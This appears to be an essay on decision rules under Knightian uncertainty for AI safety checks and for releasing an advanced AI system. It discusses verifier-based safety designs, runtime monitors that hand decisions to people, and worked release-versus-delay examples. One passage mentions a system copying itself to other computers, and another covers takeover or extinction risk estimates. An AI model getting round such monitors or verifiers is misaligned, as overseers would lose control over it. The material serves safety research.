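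They also suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before doing something risky. The prior would then not need to contain one complete and correct model of the world, a requirement that infra-Bayesian hypotheses are also meant to remove.

### World models that contain sets

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes what would happen after each output of the AI system, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, which they call a key challenge.

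Their clearest use for sets is human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and simple enough for an auditor to understand. The world model can instead give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

Suppose model A's figure of 0.01 holds only if the grid's operators respond to an alarm, and the chance of a blackout is 0.2 if they ignore it. If the modeller makes no claim about how often operators ignore alarms, model A gives a range from 0.01 to 0.2. An infra-Bayesian agent would take the worst case within model A and then average over the four models, which raises the estimate from 0.054 to 0.168.

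Data affect this range differently from how they affect a set taken from a posterior. The four models are competing hypotheses, so new data can eliminate some of them. The range within model A covers behaviour that the modeller has chosen not to predict, so a year of prompt responses to alarms would not narrow it unless she also assumed that the operators' habits would last.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include too much rather than too little, as the merged tiger model did. At the far end of their scale, there is no world model and the specification must hold in every possible world. This requirement may work for some properties of a computer program, but no useful action on a power grid is harmless in every possible world.

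David Dalrymple has pursued these ideas as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body whose Safeguarded AI programme supports such work. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, formal verification and the programme's social side, and it still listed funding as open in September 2026. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge ARIA's support for their work on robust bandits, though that work is still far from providing a check on a deployed AI system.

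For situations where probabilities are not enough, they cite a short introduction to imprecise beliefs that Dalrymple published in July 2026. The complexity of people is one practical reason to go beyond a single model. The joint article from 2024 gives another, which is that a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time.

Dalrymple has become doubtful about the timing. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

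### When every model is wrong

Suppose a power line fails on half of all very hot days and never on other days, and that 2% of days are very hot. A safety check uses two models, neither of which includes the weather. One gives a 0.01 chance of failure every day and the other gives 0.05. After 1,000 days with ten failures, the evidence favours the first model by more than ten billion to one. The posterior average is then 0.01, and so is the estimate from the worst plausible model under any practical cut-off. Both estimates stay at 0.01 on the next very hot day, when the true chance is 0.5.

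More data would only increase the check's confidence. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, but closeness is measured over all observations, and the dangerous ones may be rare. Their bounds on harm assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability. Cohen and Hutter need the same assumption, even though their agent can ask a mentor for help. The agent asks only when its own models predict a gain from asking or a worst-case value of zero, so an agent with the wrong models may fail to ask when it needs to.

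A model that contains a set of probabilities can leave out the weather and still be correct. "The chance of failure on any day is between 0 and 0.5" is true, and a check that used it would report 0.5 on the hot day. But it would also report 0.5 on every other day, which would block repairs on the 98% of days when the line is perfectly safe. A set can also be wrong, as this one would be if the modeller had put the upper limit at 0.1. Kosoy and Pathak's learner has the same limitation, since it relies on one of its partial hypotheses being true.

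Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself show that such models are possible. This is unconvincing because the system needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while the verifier has to cover every route. They also point out that any approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This gives other people a chance to find omissions such as the missing weather.

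Their other answer is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proven safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would need an ε of about 0.00001. The posterior can't supply ε, because it only measures how probable the listed models are relative to each other.

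They also want people or software to monitor, while the system runs, whether the model still applies. A monitor could detect that the records contain only about 20 days as hot as today and pass the decision to a person, without any information about how heat affects the line. This would work only if someone had thought to record the temperature.

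## Releasing or delaying an advanced AI system under ambiguity

A safety check can block a single action while the rest of an AI system keeps running. But someone must first decide whether to release the system, often with less evidence than a grid operator has about a power line. The example below is invented, and its payoffs are assumptions, not estimates for any real system.

### An invented decision

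A company has trained an advanced AI system and can release it now or delay for a year of safety work. A successful release is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −100. If releasing now has a chance *p* of catastrophe, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Delay lowers the value of success to 6 but halves the chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 6 − 53*p*. The two options break even when *p* is about 0.07. The company can say only that *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.2.

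| Rule | Release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a single estimate of 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.35 | Release |
| Maxmin | −12 | −4.6 | Delay |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 7.4 | 3.43 | Delay |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.25 on the worst case | 3.7 | 3.0 | Release |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.5 on the worst case | −1.6 | 0.4 | Delay |
| E-admissibility | Permitted | Permitted | Either |

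The Hurwicz rule switches from release to delay when the weight on the worst case reaches about 0.32. A Bayesian's choice depends on her prior. If she spreads it evenly over the range, her average for *p* is 0.105 and she delays. If she spreads it evenly over the logarithm of *p*, because she is unsure even of the order of magnitude, her average for *p* is about 0.063 and she releases.

Both options do worst when *p* is 0.2, so a company using maxmin makes the same choice as a Bayesian company certain that *p* is 0.2. As with the grower's choice of crop, an outsider can't tell from this one decision which rule the company used.

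### A rival who may go first

So far the company has not counted any danger that arises only if it delays. Suppose a less careful rival might release its own system during the year, and the company knows only that this adds a 0 to 15% chance of losing a further 100. The worst case for delay then falls from −4.6 to −19.6, while the worst case for release is still −12, so release is now the maxmin choice.

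Other ambiguities can change the answer again.

| What the company counts | Worst case, release | Worst case, delay | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own system's chance of catastrophe | −12 | −4.6 | Delay |
| Also a rival that may go first if the company delays | −12 | −19.6 | Release |
| Also a rival that may go ahead whatever the company does | −27 | −19.6 | Delay |
| No rival, but safety work that may not reduce the risk at all | −12 | −15.2 | Release |

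The company's own system is equally dangerous in all four cases. Maxmin therefore does not always favour delay, and an executive who wants to release the system can get that answer by adding a danger of delaying. A Bayesian could give an unlikely danger little weight, as with the traveller's far-fetched storm.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. A regulator whose rules cover both companies can stop the rival too, which removes the extra danger of delay. Under maxmin, the regulator should then require a delay, even though either company would release if it decided alone.

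### When regulators may assume the worst

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks when regulators may use a rule he calls maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes instead of their worst expected values. He begins with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a precautionary principle for realistic threats.

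Sunstein says the rule risks being trivial when all three conditions hold, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. But in real disputes the cautious option is usually expensive. He argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that paid to remove every uncertain danger of catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards with a 90% chance of doing serious harm.

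Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. In his example, one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Under maximin, one chooses the first, whose worst case is better by 1 but whose best case is worse by 5. Sunstein would accept this choice if the difference between −5 and −6 were a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly mattered.

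This comparison requires a view of how much each difference counts, but it doesn't require probabilities. In the first version of the release decision, delay is better by 7.4 in the worst case and worse by 3.43 in the best case. Someone who counts these differences equally will delay. Counting them equally is the same as using the Hurwicz rule with a weight of one half, or estimating *p* at 0.105.

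Sunstein's support for maximin has varied. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called it appealing whenever uncertainty is present. His article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that it is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four exceptions. In 2024 he concluded that strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks no simple rule can settle the hardest cases.

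Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which policymakers should use maximin. If regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he thinks they should not wait until they can calculate that risk precisely. He allows that regulation could still be unjustified if they judge its uncertain costs to outweigh its uncertain benefits. But a policymaker who can make that judgement is already weighing costs and benefits and does not need maximin.

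Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects the rule. He argues that policymakers can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice, and that every choice implies a bet about probabilities. Sunstein replies to this kind of argument that people could infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but this wouldn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

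Phillips-Robins also objects to Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. To apply it, regulators have to decide how probable a threat must be, and then they might as well use those probabilities in an ordinary cost–benefit analysis. He adds that catastrophe is often possible whichever policy is chosen, since AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, and that no policy completely rules out the worst outcome, so maximin can't rank the policies.

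A credal set answers this last objection. Release and delay can both end in a catastrophe worth −100, but their lower expectations are −12 and −4.6, so maxmin expected utility does rank them. The same rule handles Phillips-Robins's example of a drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of seriously harming millions of people. Maximin rejects the drug because of its worst outcome. If 0.001% is the upper limit and five million people take the drug, the highest expected number of people harmed is only 50, so a regulator using maxmin expected utility could approve it. But this answer depends on an upper limit on the probability, which supports his point that regulators need numbers.

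### Best guesses and limited reasoners

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against basing such decisions on a precise best guess. He thinks that having to act doesn't give anyone a precise belief, and that a single number can be more precise than the evidence supports. If release looks better under some distributions in a person's set and delay looks better under others, then on his view her beliefs about the consequences don't favour either. The argument about two bets that Grilo recommended was meant to counter such conclusions.

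Under this position, the company doesn't have to invent a number, but it gets little help in deciding. Both options remain permissible even if the value of a successful release rises from 10 to 12, since delay is still better whenever *p* is above about 0.1. The company would need some other reason to choose, such as a promise to its customers or a duty not to impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

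Soares, who used the weighted coin to criticise maxmin, thinks a Bayesian can follow most of the good advice given in the name of Knightian uncertainty. He means a bounded Bayesian, who can't think of every hypothesis or work out an exact probability. She can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", look for new hypotheses, and expect her estimates to change. To judge the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years, for example, she would ask whether surprises are more likely to help or hinder the search. If she has no idea, she keeps her estimate but holds it with less confidence.

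Soares's Bayesian can also value information that a maxmin agent would consider worthless. Suppose the company thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2, and a quick test could reveal which before it decides. Without the test, it delays, which is worth about 0.4. With the test, it would release if *p* is 0.01, which is worth 8.9, and delay if *p* is 0.2, which is worth −4.6, for an average of 2.15. The test is therefore worth about 1.7. A maxmin company that considers the whole range possible would assign no value to the test, because its worst case is −4.6 with or without it.

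DiGiovanni would question the equal weights in this calculation. If the company put only a 10% chance on *p* being 0.2, then without the test it would release the system, and the test would be worth about 0.7. A Bayesian can tell the company to test if the test is cheap enough, but the most the company should pay depends on weights that the evidence hardly constrains.

### How people report the risk

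People can also disagree about a risk because they report uncertainty differently. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two conventions. Some people report what their model of the future implies, while others first adjust for gaps in the model that they can't identify. A person of the first kind may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and a listener of the second kind may answer that nobody can predict the future so well. The two then argue about forecasting instead of the reasons for expecting a catastrophe.

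Ngo recommends wording that both kinds of people can accept, such as "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". He advises people who give numbers to say how much they have allowed for unknown gaps in their models. One reader replied that such gaps are reassuring only if there are good grounds for optimism outside the model. If a developer's model implies a low risk, allowing for the gaps would probably raise the estimate.

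Ngo suggests giving separate figures for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. The company might report 1% for catastrophe, 80% for no catastrophe and 19% for Knightian uncertainty. If the 19% could go either way, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20%. Ngo observes that people often simplify such a report by adding the uncertain part to the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof. The company would then put the risk at 1% and release if the burden is on those who predict a catastrophe, or put it at 20% and delay if the burden is on those who claim safety. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a strong version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity. That version doesn't decide between release and delay when a rival may release first, since someone could equally ask the company to prove that delay is safe.

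Knightian uncertainty affects the release decision here, though Ngo thinks it often makes little difference to decisions because possibilities that people can't conceive of are hard to act on. If the company ignores the 19% and rescales the rest, it estimates the chance of catastrophe at about 1.2% and releases the system. If it counts at least a third of the 19% as catastrophe, it delays.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes similar figures. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which he calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so a star is possible on four sides in six, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who guessed from the three visible sides would put the probability at one in three. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the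 evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. The figure of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and the rest against it. It could also come from someone with almost no evidence, who finds 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and is ignorant about the rest. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25 in the first case, but 0.001 and 0.997 in the second.

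Lohn doesn't use credal sets, and he warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines the judgments of experts who disagree. They can serve as limits for a single assessment. In that case, to set an upper limit of 0.2 on the probability of catastrophe, the company needs evidence against catastrophe with a weight of 0.8. A developer who says only that it can't rule out a catastrophe has given no upper limit below 1.

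### Sets matched to the stakes

The maxmin rule uses the same set however high the stakes. Hill describes an alternative that he and the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Seamus Bradley of earlier parts) have defended. The agent's beliefs consist of a series of sets, each inside the next, with wider sets representing judgements she holds with more confidence. A separate rule specifies how much confidence a decision needs, and higher stakes require a wider set.

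Suppose the company is fairly confident that *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.2, and less confident that it lies between 0.03 and 0.06. It could release the system to everyone or first run a small trial, where every gain and loss is a thousandth as large. If it uses the wider set for both decisions, then under maxmin it delays both the trial and the full release. If it uses the narrower set only for the trial, the trial's worst cases are 3.4 thousandths for going ahead and 2.8 thousandths for waiting, so it runs the trial but still delays the full release.

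This fits the common practice of releasing a product in stages. It also separates belief from caution, which a single maxmin set mixes. Hill considers that mixing a problem for public decisions, where experts usually provide the facts and society the values. Experts can instead supply the series of sets, while a board or a government decides how much confidence a release requires.

The company still has to measure the stakes correctly. A trial doesn't limit the harm to a thousandth of that from a full release if the system could copy itself to other computers or if a user could publish it. The company could also end up approving a full release that it would reject with the wide set, by splitting it into a thousand small steps and approving each with the narrow set. To prevent this, it would have to treat the steps as one decision.

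High stakes don't always favour delay either. If the rival may go first, a wider set can raise the upper limits for both dangers. With limits of 0.2 for *p* and 15% for the rival, the company releases under maxmin. If the wider set raises these to 0.4 and 20%, the worst case is −34 for release and about −35 for delay, so the company still releases. If only the limit for *p* rises to 0.4, the worst case for delay is about −30, so the company delays.

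### Whether a set's limits are arbitrary

A Bayesian may object that the company has no better grounds for limits of 0.01 and 0.2 than for a best guess of 0.05. Elga's opponents faced the same objection about a range of 10% to 80%. The objection matters to the extent that moving the limits changes the choice.

In the version without a rival, the lower limit does not affect the maxmin choice, and the upper limit matters only if it could lie below 0.07. Upper limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 all lead to delay. The company therefore only has to ask whether its evidence excludes every *p* above 0.07. This is often easier to answer than whether the average *p* is above 0.07, because one credible hypothesis with a higher *p* is enough to settle it. But this also makes delay more likely, because evidence about a new technology rarely excludes much.

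The rival removes this advantage. If the upper limit for *p* is 0.2, maxmin favours delay when the upper limit for the chance the rival adds is 7%, and release when it is 8%. Nobody could justify choosing one of these limits over the other. A Bayesian has the same difficulty with her estimates of the two dangers, so in this version the set's limits are as arbitrary as her prior.

The problem remains if the company derives the range from smaller judgements. Tokson suggests estimating the risk of extinction from AI by multiplying the chances that someone develops AI more capable than people, that it doesn't share human goals, and that it then causes extinction. Each chance has some historical precedent, such as native species that died out after more capable ones arrived. If each lies between 0.2 and 0.6, given that the earlier events happen, the product lies between 0.008 and 0.216. These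 limits are close to the company's, so it delays under maxmin. If the upper limit for each were 0.4, the product would be at most 0.064, and the company would release. The decision depends on whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the right upper limit for three chances that people can judge only by loose analogy.

Limits are most useful when they all lie on one side of the break-even point. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they know nothing about the probabilities within that range, and even if the lower limit should have been $120 million. If safety tests gave the company good grounds to put *p* below 0.07, and no rival mattered, every rule in the first table would favour release.
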